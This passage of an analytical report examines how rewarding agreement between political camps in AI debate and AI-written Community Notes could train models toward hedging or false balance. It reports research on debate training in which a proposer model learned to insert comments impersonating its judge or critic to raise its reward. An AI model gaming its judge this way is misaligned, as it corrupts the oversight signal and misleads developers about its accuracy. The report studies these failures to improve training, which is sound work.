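It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from wording. The AI notes were longer and harder to read than the human notes. Accounting for length, readability, tone and the number of links reduced the estimated advantage only from about 0.10 to 0.09. Better sources may have mattered more. AI notes cited Reuters almost five times as often as human notes, and raters who liked an AI note were more likely to praise its sources than raters who liked a human note.

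Criticism may also improve a draft. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) cites a laboratory study by Mohammadi and Yasseri, which found that argumentative AI feedback could be the most effective kind for improving human-written notes. This slightly supports debate, since a writer who has to answer an opponent may produce a note that fewer people can dismiss.

The reasons raters gave for marking notes down suggest a limit to what better wording and sources can do. Among raters who found fault with a note, an average of 15.4% called the AI notes argumentative or biased, compared with 22.3% for human notes. Complaints about missing or unreliable sources were also less common for AI notes, at 21.8% compared with 26.5%. But 24.0% called the AI notes incorrect, about the same as the 22.6% for human notes. Neutral language and better sources apparently reduced objections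 to how the notes made their case, but the remaining critics were about as likely to dispute the facts.

Critics were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (36.6%, compared with 25.7%). Li and Bakker attribute this largely to the system taking jokes and opinions literally. Some partisans may also have given this reason because a neutral, well-sourced note left them little else to object to. The published figures combine raters from both camps, so they can't separate the two explanations. They also don't show whether better writing would have helped the notes about Pratt, which failed despite citing the county's own results.

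## What a debater learns when both camps must be won

A volunteer whose accurate note fails can drop it and write another, but training adjusts an AI debater after every verdict, so whatever the rule rewards becomes more common in its arguments. What the debater would learn under a cross-camp rule depends on easily overlooked details, such as how many judges each camp has and what happens to debates that end without agreement. A small invented model shows how much these details matter.

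### One judge from each camp

Suppose one debater defends the Senate committee's finding of no evidence that votes were altered in 2016, and the other argues that Russia changed the tallies. One judge from each party reads the debate and picks a side. The Republican judge (camp A) picks the true side with probability *a* = 0.95, and the Democratic judge (camp B) picks it with probability *b* = 0.20. These numbers are made up, and could apply to a debate about Georgia's 2020 count if the parties were swapped. Assume for now that the judges decide independently, and that *a* and *b* stay fixed however well the debaters argue.

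Both judges pick the true side in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of debates. Both pick the false side in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%, and the other 77% end without a verdict. Agreed verdicts are right 83% of the time (19 out of 23), while a judge drawn at random from the two camps would be right 57.5% of the time. Requiring agreement therefore raises accuracy but reduces coverage, the share of questions that get any verdict, to 23%.

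The odds that an agreed verdict is right are:

[*a* / (1 − *a*)] × [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

Here the odds are 19 × 0.25 = 4.75 to 1, which is the same 83%. Camp B's endorsement lowers the odds because its factor is below one. Camp A's judge alone would be right 95% of the time, but a designer who knew which camp to trust on each question wouldn't need the rule.

At *b* = 0.05 the two factors cancel out and agreement carries no information. Below that, judges who agree are wrong more often than right. At *b* = 0.02, the judges would agree in about 7% of debates and would be right in only 28% of those. A cross-camp rule is therefore least reliable when one camp is almost unanimously wrong, although it also gives few verdicts then.

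### The reward for telling the truth

Now suppose a debater earns 1 if both judges pick its side and 0 otherwise. The true side earns 0.19 on average and the false side 0.04, an advantage of 0.15. In general the advantage is *ab* − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which simplifies to *a* + *b* − 1.

Plain averaging scores each debater by the share of judges who pick its side. The true side then scores 0.575 on average and the false side 0.425, so the advantage is again 0.15. The formula for the advantage is also the same, because the two rules differ only when the judges split. In that case, agreement scoring gives both sides zero and averaging gives both sides half, so neither side gains on the other. With one judge per camp and assigned sides, requiring agreement doesn't change the average incentive to be right.

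Agreement scoring can change whom the debaters try to persuade. If training uses only a debater's own reward, raising *b* by one percentage point increases the true side's reward by 0.0095, while raising *a* by one point increases it by 0.002. The false side gains 16 times as much from winning over camp A as from winning over camp B. Each debater therefore has more reason to persuade the camp that resists it, whereas averaging rewards progress with either camp equally.

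This argument supports agreement scoring, but it depends on how training uses the rewards. Irving and colleagues proposed a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If training uses the gap between the two sides' rewards, a one-point gain is worth 0.01 in either camp, and the extra incentive to persuade the resisting camp disappears.

### Larger panels

Two judges produce noisy verdicts, so a developer might give each camp an 11-judge panel that decides by majority. If the judges are independent, this makes the rule much stricter.

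| Rule | True side wins | False side wins | No verdict | True side's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge per camp, both must agree | 19% | 4% | 77% | 0.15 |
| 11 judges per camp, both majorities must agree | 1.2% | under 0.001% | 98.8% | 0.012 |
| Majority of all 22 judges | 77.9% | 6.6% | 15.5% (ties) | 0.71 |

A majority vote exaggerates its members' tendencies. Each of the 11 judges in camp B has a 20% chance of picking the true side, but the chance that at least six of them do is only 1.2%. The two camps' verdicts now rarely agree, though when they do, they are right more than 99.9% of the time. The true side's advantage almost vanishes, even though a simple majority of all 22 judges would usually pick the truth. Averaging the 22 individual votes would keep the advantage at 0.15 and make it less noisy.

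The collapse depends on how many minds the debaters change. If they raised *b* to 0.40, the true side would win both panels in about 25% of debates, and at *b* = 0.50 it would win both in about half. The experiments on persuasion suggest that *b* does change, though they rarely tested questions on which one party is mostly wrong. Raising *b* from 0.10 to 0.20 would increase the true side's average reward by only 0.011, compared with 0.05 under averaging, so the panel rule gives debaters very little reward for early progress with a hostile camp.

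The collapse also depends on judges voting independently. If all 11 judges in a camp always voted alike, each panel would behave like one judge, and the truth would again win 19% of debates. Real panels would fall somewhere between these extremes, because members of a party share news sources and loyalties but don't all respond to an argument in the same way.

AI judges built from one model probably tend to vote alike. Carro and colleagues expanded panels of AI judges from three members to seven and found no significant change in final accuracy under any of their protocols. When most members of a single-model panel had been given the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error.

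Having three copies of a model discuss the debate until they reached a consensus lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority gave up their answer 53.8% of the time and those in the majority 5.1%, so the consensus mostly reflected which view had started with more supporters. Pressing judges to agree evidently produces more verdicts without making the extra ones trustworthy. Discussion did help panels of seven judges with different models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

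### What to do with debates that get no verdict

A developer has to decide what the undecided debates contribute to training. There are three obvious options, and they teach different things.

#### Calling the debate a tie

The developer could label an undecided debate a tie, worth one half to each side. A model trained to predict these labels would learn to give the true side a score of 0.19 + (0.77 × 0.5) = 0.575. With two 11-judge panels, the score would be 0.506, so the model would learn to score the truth and the falsehood almost equally. Adding more independent judges makes this false balance worse.

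The label is wrong because no judge in the model thought the sides were equal. One camp found the true side better and the other found it worse. Even when people do declare a draw, it may not mean that the sides are equal. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied public contests in which users compare two AI models' responses and 30% to 40% of comparisons end in a draw. Rating systems usually treat a draw as a sign that the models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later results, including draws, by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system.

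Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions than on others, and the gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. A draw in those contests therefore mainly reflects the question. A split between camps also reflects the question, but for nearly the opposite reason, because the judges disagree about who won.

#### Giving both sides zero

Giving both sides zero when the camps split avoids treating the answers as equal. With one judge per camp, and the question and sides fixed, the true side still earns 0.15 more than the false side. But it now earns only 0.19 on average on the one-sided question, compared with 0.90 on an uncontroversial question where both judges pick the truth 95% of the time. A debater with any freedom over what to argue would therefore learn to steer toward claims that both camps already accept. With 11-judge panels, nearly 99% of debates on the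 one-sided question would give the debater nothing to learn from.

#### Removing the debate

Direct preference optimization, a widely used training method, learns from pairs in which one response clearly beat the other. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes discarding tied pairs as a common approach. Discarding undecided debates in the same way would leave fairly accurate labels on an unrepresentative set of questions.

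Suppose half the debates concern uncontroversial questions and half concern one-sided ones like the example. With one judge per camp, 90.5% of the uncontroversial debates remain in the data but only 23% of the one-sided ones do, so one-sided questions fall from 50% of the data to 20%. With 11-judge panels, they fall to about 1.2%. The model would then have to answer one-sided questions using whatever it had learned from other subjects. It might answer them well, since habits such as citing good evidence could carry over. But the training would barely test whether they had, and a developer looking only at the remaining data would see excellent accuracy.

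### When debaters choose their answers

In the debates described so far, one debater had to defend the truth and the other the falsehood. If debaters choose their own answers, as in the original proposal, they can look for one that offends nobody. On the 2016 election, a debater might say that Russia attacked election systems and that experts continue to study the effects. On Georgia's count, it might say that officials confirmed the result but many voters still have concerns. Both answers could be accurate without telling the user whether anyone changed the votes or whether the recount confirmed the winner.

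Suppose judges now approve or reject each answer separately, and 55% of each camp would approve such a hedge. As before, 95% of camp A and 20% of camp B would approve the true answer.

| Score | Truth | Hedge | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two approval rates | 0.20 | 0.55 | Hedge |
| Product of the two approval rates | 0.19 | 0.30 | Hedge |
| Average of the two approval rates | 0.575 | 0.55 | Truth |

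Two natural ways to score "both camps must approve" are the minimum and the product of the camps' approval rates. Both scores favor the hedge over the truth, because strong support in camp A can't make up for weak support in camp B. The gap is far wider when each camp decides by majority vote of an 11-judge panel. Each panel would approve the hedge 63% of the time, so both would approve it 40% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the truth.

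Averaging favors the truth only narrowly in this example. A hedge with 60% approval in each camp would still win under the average. A hedge needs only about 44% in each camp to win under the product, and anything above 20% under the minimum. Averaging therefore makes it harder for a hedge to win but doesn't rule it out.

Debate has a defense against hedging that a note on X lacks, because the opponent can point out that a hedge doesn't answer the question. Suppose this attack cuts camp A's approval of the hedge to 30% and leaves camp B's at 55%. The hedge then loses to the truth if the score is the product of the two approval rates (0.165), but still wins if the score is the lower rate (0.30). The opponent can help only if some judges mind the evasion, and the minimum counts only judges in the less favorable camp.

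With assigned sides and one judge from each camp, the truth has the same advantage when both camps must agree as it does under averaging, so requiring agreement doesn't create false balance on its own. False balance appears when the developer labels a split as a tie, or when debaters can choose their answers and the score depends mainly on the less favorable camp. Larger panels strengthen both effects. Removing undecided debates or scoring them as zero mostly produces silence or avoidance, which can turn into hedging when the system has to respond.

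### How trained debaters have behaved

Published training experiments have used a single judge model with no political camps, so they test only parts of this reasoning. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported an early success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They had copies of a small open model argue over questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's expected confidence in its side, regardless of which answer was correct.

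Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, and the trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories. Consultants trained without an opponent didn't make the judge more accurate. GPT-4o, used as a second judge, ranked the versions of the debater almost exactly as the original judge did (a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants). This is mildly encouraging for a cross-camp rule, because arguments that persuaded one judge often persuaded the other.

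But neither judge had a reason to distrust the quotations. A resisting judge may doubt the source itself, and more quotations from the Senate committee or Georgia's election officials won't do much to remove that doubt. Arnesen and colleagues also found little sign that rebuttals affected the verdicts. The judge was 77% accurate with debates and 75% accurate with separate speeches for each answer, written without seeing the opponent's. If rebuttals matter so little, an opponent's attack on a hedge may be a weak defense against hedging.

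Later work trained stronger models on mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with rewards from a weaker AI judge. In their main debate setup, one player proposed a solution and the other criticized it. They sampled the judge eight times and gave the proposer the share of votes in its favor and the critic the rest. This method averages votes, but all eight came from one judge rather than from rival camps.

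Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge or the missing critic, and did so almost every time by 60% of the way through training. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. With a critic, accuracy also held up through much more training than without one. In preliminary tests, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic. That fits the concern about ties, though the researchers published few details.

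Best-of-N selection, which generates many candidate answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest, is a substitute for training that takes less compute. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used it on programming, logic and formal proof problems. On the programming problems, selecting against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, and adding a critic reversed the drop. Selecting better critics as well brought no clear further gain. The same selection would quickly find hedged answers, because a debater with 20 candidates would need only one that both camps tolerate.

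#### Errors the camps share

In the model, the judges' mistakes were independent. Partisan mistakes may even run in opposite directions, which is why agreement is useful. But members of both parties can fall for the same trick. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective mysteries. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a strong first impression. This shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

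Suppose only the false side used a trick that strong, and it shifted both camps equally in log-odds, the scale used in the study's statistical model. If the original judges would have been evenly split without the trick, *a* would fall to about 0.93 and *b* to about 0.15. The true side's advantage would drop from 0.15 to 0.08, and agreed verdicts would be right about 70% of the time instead of 83%. The real effect could be smaller, since Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge.

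A trick that decides some debates outright would do more damage. If it made both judges pick the false side in one debate out of ten, only 56% of agreed verdicts would be right. Requiring both camps to agree can't filter out an error that both make. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critics to 150 words or fewer because their judge favored longer critiques, and adding a second camp wouldn't remove that bias.

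#### Whether instructions would prevent hedging

Experiments suggest that telling debaters to answer directly would matter less than how they are rewarded. Kenton and colleagues told one version of their critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and it learned to attack ambiguities in the problem's wording. A critic told to find the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way. Likewise, a proposer told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems correctly because that earned more reward.

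Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that models already adapt to a judge's views without such training. When the models knew nothing about the judge, they rarely departed from their earlier answers. They were also more persuasive when defending their original position. That advantage would give some protection to a truth the model already accepts, if training doesn't erase it.

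The judge in that experiment had one set of views, so a model could please it by switching sides. With two judges who hold opposite views, switching sides only changes which one objects, and a vague answer becomes more attractive. Researchers could easily test this by describing a judge from each party to the models and having them choose between a direct answer and a hedge, first when the score is the average of the two judges' ratings and then when it is the lower of the two.

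## Training targets that reward agreement or the midpoint

A reporter who quotes one person on each side of a dispute offends neither side and doesn't have to work out who is right. When the evidence favors one side, this produces false balance. An AI system could learn the same habit if its training target (the label or reward it learns to match or maximize) rewards agreement between political camps or a position halfway between them.

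### False balance in newspapers

The best-known evidence comes from coverage of climate change. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied news articles published from 1988 to 2002 in four leading US newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. They tested an older idea, quoting the writer Ross Gelbspan, who argued in 1998 that giving both sides equal weight guards against bias in political stories but misleads readers when the question is scientific.

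Boykoff and Boykoff sampled 636 of 3,543 articles and classified the 340 that discussed whether human activity was warming the planet. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35% presented both views but emphasized the human contribution, which they considered closest to the science. About 6% emphasized doubt, and 6% presented only the human contribution. Coverage differed significantly from the scientific view in every year from 1990 on, but not in 1988 or 1989.

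Boykoff and Boykoff blamed the professional norm of balance, not partisan reporters. Reporters often rely on balance instead of checking scientific claims because they lack the time or expertise to check them. A cross-camp rule has a similar appeal because it lets a platform or an AI developer score statements without deciding which are true.

Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a real problem in this coverage but objects to how Boykoff and Boykoff classified articles' coverage of proposals for action. They treated the need for immediate, mandatory measures as a point of scientific agreement, but what governments should do is a separate question from what the science says. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the 53% figure, which concerns only the cause of warming.

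### What paired voices do to readers

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether false balance misleads readers, which a study of newspapers can't show. Participants had information that should have protected them. In three experiments, they estimated the scores a review site had given ten unnamed films. Critics had agreed that five of the films were good and had disagreed about the other five, which were mediocre. All participants saw how many critics had given each film a positive, mixed or negative review. Some also read an excerpt from the most favorable review and one from the least favorable, with instructions explaining how Koehler had chosen the excerpts.

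The excerpts added almost no information to the full count, yet people who read them distinguished less sharply between good and mediocre films. The effect was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in the three experiments. It was largest when Koehler asked people to rate each excerpt, which forced them to pay attention to it. In that experiment, people who read the excerpts still rated good films an average of 30.5 points higher than mediocre ones on a 100-point scale, compared with 35.1 points for people who saw only the count. The excerpts had a much larger effect on perceived agreement, about one standard deviation, and led readers to greatly overestimate how much the critics disagreed.

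Koehler then used real statements that a panel of economists had evaluated. The economists largely agreed about a carbon tax and surge pricing, but were divided about the minimum wage and the effect of robots. All 402 participants saw the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain, and some also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement, and were less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that about a third fewer people saw a consensus.

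These experiments measured what people thought the experts believed, not what people believed themselves. Earlier evidence was also mixed. Koehler cites a 2004 study by Corbett and Durfee in which quoting a disagreeing expert in a newspaper article had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed to readers.

#### Stating the weight of evidence

The usual remedy is to quote both sides and then explain where most of the evidence lies. Imundo (2021), working with David Rapp, tested this in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, whether or not the contrarian was an expert and even when the mainstream view appeared beside it. People who read a statement emphasizing the broad consensus gave less weight to climate change deniers, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*.

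This result is compatible with Koehler's because the experiments made different comparisons. Imundo and Rapp found that stating the consensus is better than not stating it. Koehler gave all readers a complete count of expert opinion and found that adding the paired comments still distorted their judgments somewhat. Together, the results suggest that stating the weight of evidence reduces the distortion without removing it.

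### Equal time for two debaters

Debate normally gives each side the same number of turns, so a judge hears one voice per side, much as Koehler's readers did. If the format makes a settled question look open, the debater defending the correct answer starts at a disadvantage.

In the debate experiments, this disadvantage didn't cancel out the benefits. Judges of the COVID-19 claims became more accurate after debates, and so did judges whom Carro and colleagues had initially given false beliefs. However, COVID-19 skeptics who began with the wrong answer corrected it less often after a debate than after hearing only an advocate for the truth. Some of that gap may come from the mere presence of an opposing voice, and some from the opponent's arguments.

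Koehler's comparison group already had nearly all the relevant information, so the comments could only distract from it. Most debate judges start out knowing little about the question, and a debate gives them information. False balance is therefore a bigger risk when the judge already has a good summary of the evidence. A judge who knew that Georgia's hand recount had confirmed Biden's win might well become less sure of it after three rounds in which a skilled debater had equal time to dispute it. The debater defending the recount can point out how lopsided the evidence is, but the opponent can dispute that too.

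A small loss of confidence matters if training uses the judge's confidence as the reward, as Arnesen and colleagues did. If a judge's confidence in the true side falls from 90% to 75%, the true side still wins, but its margin over the false side shrinks from 80 points to 50, which weakens the incentive to tell the truth. Researchers could measure the loss by giving all judges an accurate count of expert opinion, showing a debate to half of them, and comparing the two groups' confidence in the true side.

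### Community feedback as a reward

Li and colleagues propose rewarding an AI note writer with the predicted bridging score of its draft, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. The method would draw on ratings from the whole community, whereas ordinary training on human preferences often relies on a small group of people choosing between pairs of answers.

As a training reward, the bridging score gives credit even to notes that fall below the cutoff for publication. In the simplified example of bridging, the note that only camp A liked had an intercept of 0.30. That note fails on X, which requires 0.40, but it would still get a reward of 0.30 in training. Raising either camp's average rating by 0.10 would add 0.05 to the reward. Training on the raw score is therefore much like averaging the two camps' ratings, and neither camp has a veto. A developer who rewarded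 only drafts expected to reach Helpful status would restore the veto.

Even without a veto, the reward favors bland notes. If both camps would rate a vague note 0.55, subtracting the global average of 0.2 gives it an intercept of 0.35, which is higher than that of an accurate note only camp A likes. This is the same problem as the hedge in the debate examples. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximize the predicted score would quickly find "a safe, bland optimum", and that AI-written notes could converge on a single inoffensive style.

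They suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style, framing or research. That would make the notes more varied, but an evasive note can be original, so the reward wouldn't specifically train a model to tell camp B something unwelcome.

Li and colleagues also worry that better models will be able to assemble seemingly solid evidence for almost any claim, making errors harder for raters to spot. They mention automatic source checking as a research direction, and this addresses the danger more directly than rewarding novelty does. They would also keep human raters in charge of which notes appear, so raters could reject a polished but inaccurate note, though they couldn't recover an accurate one that the model had learned not to write.

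Li and colleagues proposed this method but did not train a model with it, so their warnings are predictions. Li and Bakker tested AI-written notes on X, but the system that wrote them was instructed to write for people with different viewpoints, so the ratings don't show what a model would learn from the reward.

### Rewarding the midpoint

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write consensus statements for people with differing preferences. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, describe this as the closest earlier method to their own, which rewards a model for landing halfway between left and right.

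The aim was to reduce covert bias, in which a model takes no open position but treats comparable subjects differently. In the main example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request but declined to criticize Islam as a whole.

The Political Consistency Training method uses about 1,000 prompts, half of which ask the model to describe a political topic. For each of these topics, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two accounts to serve as anchors, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. An AI judge then rates the trained model's answer on a scale from 1 (as slanted as the left anchor) to 5 (as slanted as the right anchor), and a rating of 3 receives the highest reward.

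A model could reach the midpoint by saying nothing of substance, so the judge also scores each answer for helpfulness. The reward is the product of a slant value and a helpfulness value. Multiplying the published values gives these rewards.

| Slant of the answer | No real evaluation | Vague conclusion | Genuine conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Somewhat left or right | 0 | 2 | 6 |
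| As slanted as an anchor | 0 | 1 | 3 |

This strongly discourages hedging, because a vague answer at the midpoint scores a third as much as a balanced answer that reaches a conclusion, and less than a substantive answer that leans somewhat to one side. In the debate examples, by contrast, a hedged answer could score higher than a true one.

On a one-sided question, though, the reward depends on where the judge places the plain, correct answer. Suppose a model answers that Georgia's hand recount confirmed Biden's win and that the claims of decisive fraud are unfounded. This answer earns 12 if the judge rates it as balanced, but only 3 if the judge rates it as slanted as the left anchor, which is less than the 4 that a vague answer about continuing concerns would earn. A plain answer that there was no evidence that Russia altered votes in 2016 would carry the same risk at the other end of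 the scale.

Phan and colleagues took some precautions that reduce this risk. They told Gemini not to make incorrect claims in either anchor, so the midpoint should fall between two accurate accounts with different emphases. They also gave the judge a list of 38 manipulation techniques to look for, including false balance. But when they audited the anchors, they checked only whether each pair differed enough and slanted in the intended direction, not whether the facts were correct. The judge also doesn't score false balance separately, so the results wouldn't show whether it had missed any.

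The other half of the prompts are requests to explain how good or bad something is, such as a policy or a politician. The reward is higher for answers that comply and cite specific evidence, such as dates and statistics. The judge's instructions don't include checking that evidence. A model might therefore learn to produce convincing statistics for either side, whether or not the statistics are accurate.

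#### Results

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and tested it on 50 pairs of left- and right-coded subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan or socialism and capitalism. They asked it to praise and criticize each subject in several ways, which produced 1,000 pairs of answers. A different AI judge, GPT-5.5, scored how similar the tone and framing were within each pair (sentiment consistency) and how fully each answer followed the prompt (helpfulness consistency).

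| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the other models tested | 47.4% | 87.6% |

The trained model also had the best average score under three other AI judges, so the improvement doesn't depend on using GPT-5.5 as the judge. The gains are large for a small model and a modest amount of training.

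They are good evidence of more equal treatment, but equal treatment isn't always accurate. Most of the pairs are people, institutions or broad ideas, which are reasonable to treat similarly by default. But one pair is veganism and the carnivore diet, and the evidence on their health effects may well favor one over the other. If so, a model that praised and criticized both equally would score well on consistency while misinforming its users.

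Training also moved the model's policy preferences toward the center. The researchers had it choose between pairs of policy proposals and compared its choices with those of simulated politicians. On the resulting scale, Joe Biden was at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at 9.5. The model moved from −8.1 to −5.0, so it was still closer to the Democrats after training.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that "the midpoint on any individual issue is not necessarily the consensus position". They suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that studies an issue before making recommendations. An assembly might reach a position far from the midpoint if the arguments supported it. Its views would be a more defensible target than the midpoint on policy questions, but on factual questions the target should still be the evidence.

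#### Accuracy after training

Phan and colleagues report no test of factual accuracy after the training. Their closest measure of hedging is how often a model volunteers opposing views when a prompt asks for only one side. On a test that Anthropic designed, this rate rose only slightly, from 39% to 43%, while refusals fell from 4% to zero. The training evidently didn't make the model hedge habitually, but the measure doesn't distinguish caveats that the evidence supports from unsupported ones.

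*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) scored each answer separately on how strongly it argued for liberal positions and how strongly it argued for conservative ones. Using two scores distinguishes an answer that develops both positions from one that develops neither, whereas both answers might land at the midpoint of a single scale. The researchers moved three models across a wide political range by changing the weight on each score. The models' results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed roughly stable across these settings, although some trained models did worse than the originals.

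A model's political tone can therefore change without much damage to its general knowledge. But a model can become evasive about elections while keeping its knowledge of chemistry and law, and a multiple-choice test doesn't show how it would answer an open question about elections.

Gaebler and colleagues measured political lean by asking an AI judge whether liberal or conservative Americans would like an answer more. When the evidence favors one camp, a correct answer counts as leaning toward that camp because its members would like it more. Training a model to show no measured lean on such questions would therefore move it away from the evidence.

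### Truthfulness and a left lean

Fulay and colleagues reported in 2024 that reward models trained to favor truthful statements also came to favor the left. Phan and colleagues take this result to mean that developers need to correct for political bias after training.

The conclusion follows only if the lean is an error. Suppose a set of true statements includes many about human-caused warming and few about the safety of nuclear power. A reward model that learned them correctly would favor more statements welcome to Democrats than to Republicans. Moving it to the midpoint would make it less accurate. A different set of true statements might produce a smaller lean, or one toward the right.

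The lean would be a genuine bias if it spread to questions that facts can't settle. Learning that the climate is warming, for example, gives a model no reason to prefer higher taxes. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train a model on equal numbers of statements unwelcome to each camp, then measure its lean on factual questions and on questions of value.

The political lean found in earlier studies may partly reflect the test format. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, points out that many studies make a model agree or disagree with political statements, which rules out a balanced answer. When Tam instead gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the openings of 84 sentences to complete, the model produced neutral text that covered several perspectives.

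This objection is reasonable for studies of what chatbots believe, but it is less relevant to reward models. A reward model scores some answers higher than others, and those scores shape the model it trains. A lean in the scores can matter even if the trained model later gives balanced answers.

More recent results count against the idea that accuracy forces a model to the left. Gaebler and colleagues moved the same model in either direction with little change in its general knowledge. Commercial models also differ on Phan and colleagues' scale of policy preferences, where GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0 and Grok 4.3 scored 3.0. Their developers presumably all want accurate models, so other training choices must affect a model's political position. However, neither comparison repeats the original experiment or tests accuracy on politically contested facts.

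### Even-handedness at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has published instructions on even-handedness for Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, and adds them to every conversation on its website. Phan and colleagues reprint them with slight changes. When a user asks for an argument in favor of a position, the model should give the best case its defenders would make and attribute it to them. It should end with opposing perspectives or disputes about the evidence, even if it agrees with the position. On political topics "where debate is ongoing", the model may decline to give its own opinion and offer "a fair and accurate overview of existing positions" instead.

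The instructions protect accuracy mainly by separating what the model believes from what it argues on someone else's behalf. If a user asks for the case that Democrats stole the 2020 election, the model should close by explaining why the evidence doesn't support it. But the same instruction also calls for a closing paragraph when a user asks for the case that the count was sound. If the model listed the objections there without saying how weak they are, the user would see opposing voices side by side, as in Koehler's experiments.

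The phrase about ongoing debate is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whose debate counts. Half of Republicans still say the 2020 election was rigged, so the debate continues among voters, though not among the officials who counted the ballots. If public disagreement is enough to keep the model from taking a position, a political camp can make a settled question look open by continuing to dispute the answer.

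Phan and colleagues found that adding these instructions raised the model's sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% and lowered its helpfulness consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%. Its tone became more even, but many answers that had fully done what the user asked now did only part of it. We would expect roughly this if the model was adding more caveats, which may or may not have been warranted.

Anthropic's evaluation uses pairs of requests from opposite sides of a dispute. A grader judges whether the model helped both sides equally well, how often it refused, and how often it brought up opposing views. None of these scores measures factual accuracy. A model that wrote equally persuasive falsehoods for both sides could score well on helping them equally.

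Rewarding a model for treating paired prompts equally can reduce its accuracy, depending on the pairs. The evidence supports neither the claim that Russia changed the 2016 vote counts nor the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election, so an accurate model should treat them much alike, and one that debunked only one of them would be biased. But if one prompt asks for the case that Russia changed the 2016 vote counts and the other asks for the case that it didn't, equally strong answers would be false balance.

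Anthropic's broader rules cover accuracy separately from even-handedness. Gaebler and colleagues turned the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 into 329 criteria for scoring answers. Some of these concern accuracy or overstated certainty, and others concern political argument. A developer could therefore reward accuracy and even-handedness separately and notice when they conflict.

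OpenAI's rules for model behavior put its neutrality goals under the heading "Seek the truth together", which at least makes truth the stated purpose. According to Phan and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 evaluation of political bias scores individual responses for five techniques of bias and doesn't compare how helpful the model is to opposing sides. This method doesn't require mirror-image answers, so it may be less likely to penalize a model for saying that the evidence favors one side. Much would depend on whether the grader treats a one-sided conclusion as biased without first checking whether it is correct.

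### Measured or only predicted

Tam's experiment comes closest to showing false balance in a trained model. The 84 sentence openings covered some scientific topics, including evolution by natural selection. Before the training that turned Llama into an assistant, the model often continued political sentences in a partisan voice. Tam reports that after the training, its output on all 84 was neutral and covered multiple perspectives.

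If the model gave evolution and its critics equal standing, that was false balance. But Tam was studying partisanship and did not grade the answers against the evidence. An answer could also cover several perspectives on evolution without false balance, for example by describing different mechanisms. The model had not been trained to give politically middle answers, so the experiment doesn't show what that training would do.

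*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) measured even-handedness in one experiment and accuracy in another. In the first, the researchers trained a model on political articles labeled with their known slant, then asked it for unbiased writing. On Anthropic's paired prompts, 64.8% of its responses were even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training on the same articles without labels. The original model, before training on the articles, scored 82.0%. The second experiment used a similar method to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong sums, which, unlike the political articles, could be checked against an answer key. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%.

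The claim that these training targets cause false balance is therefore still a prediction. The experiments show that training can make political answers more symmetrical without a large increase in hedging, but not whether it makes a model less likely to state a correct answer that one camp dislikes.

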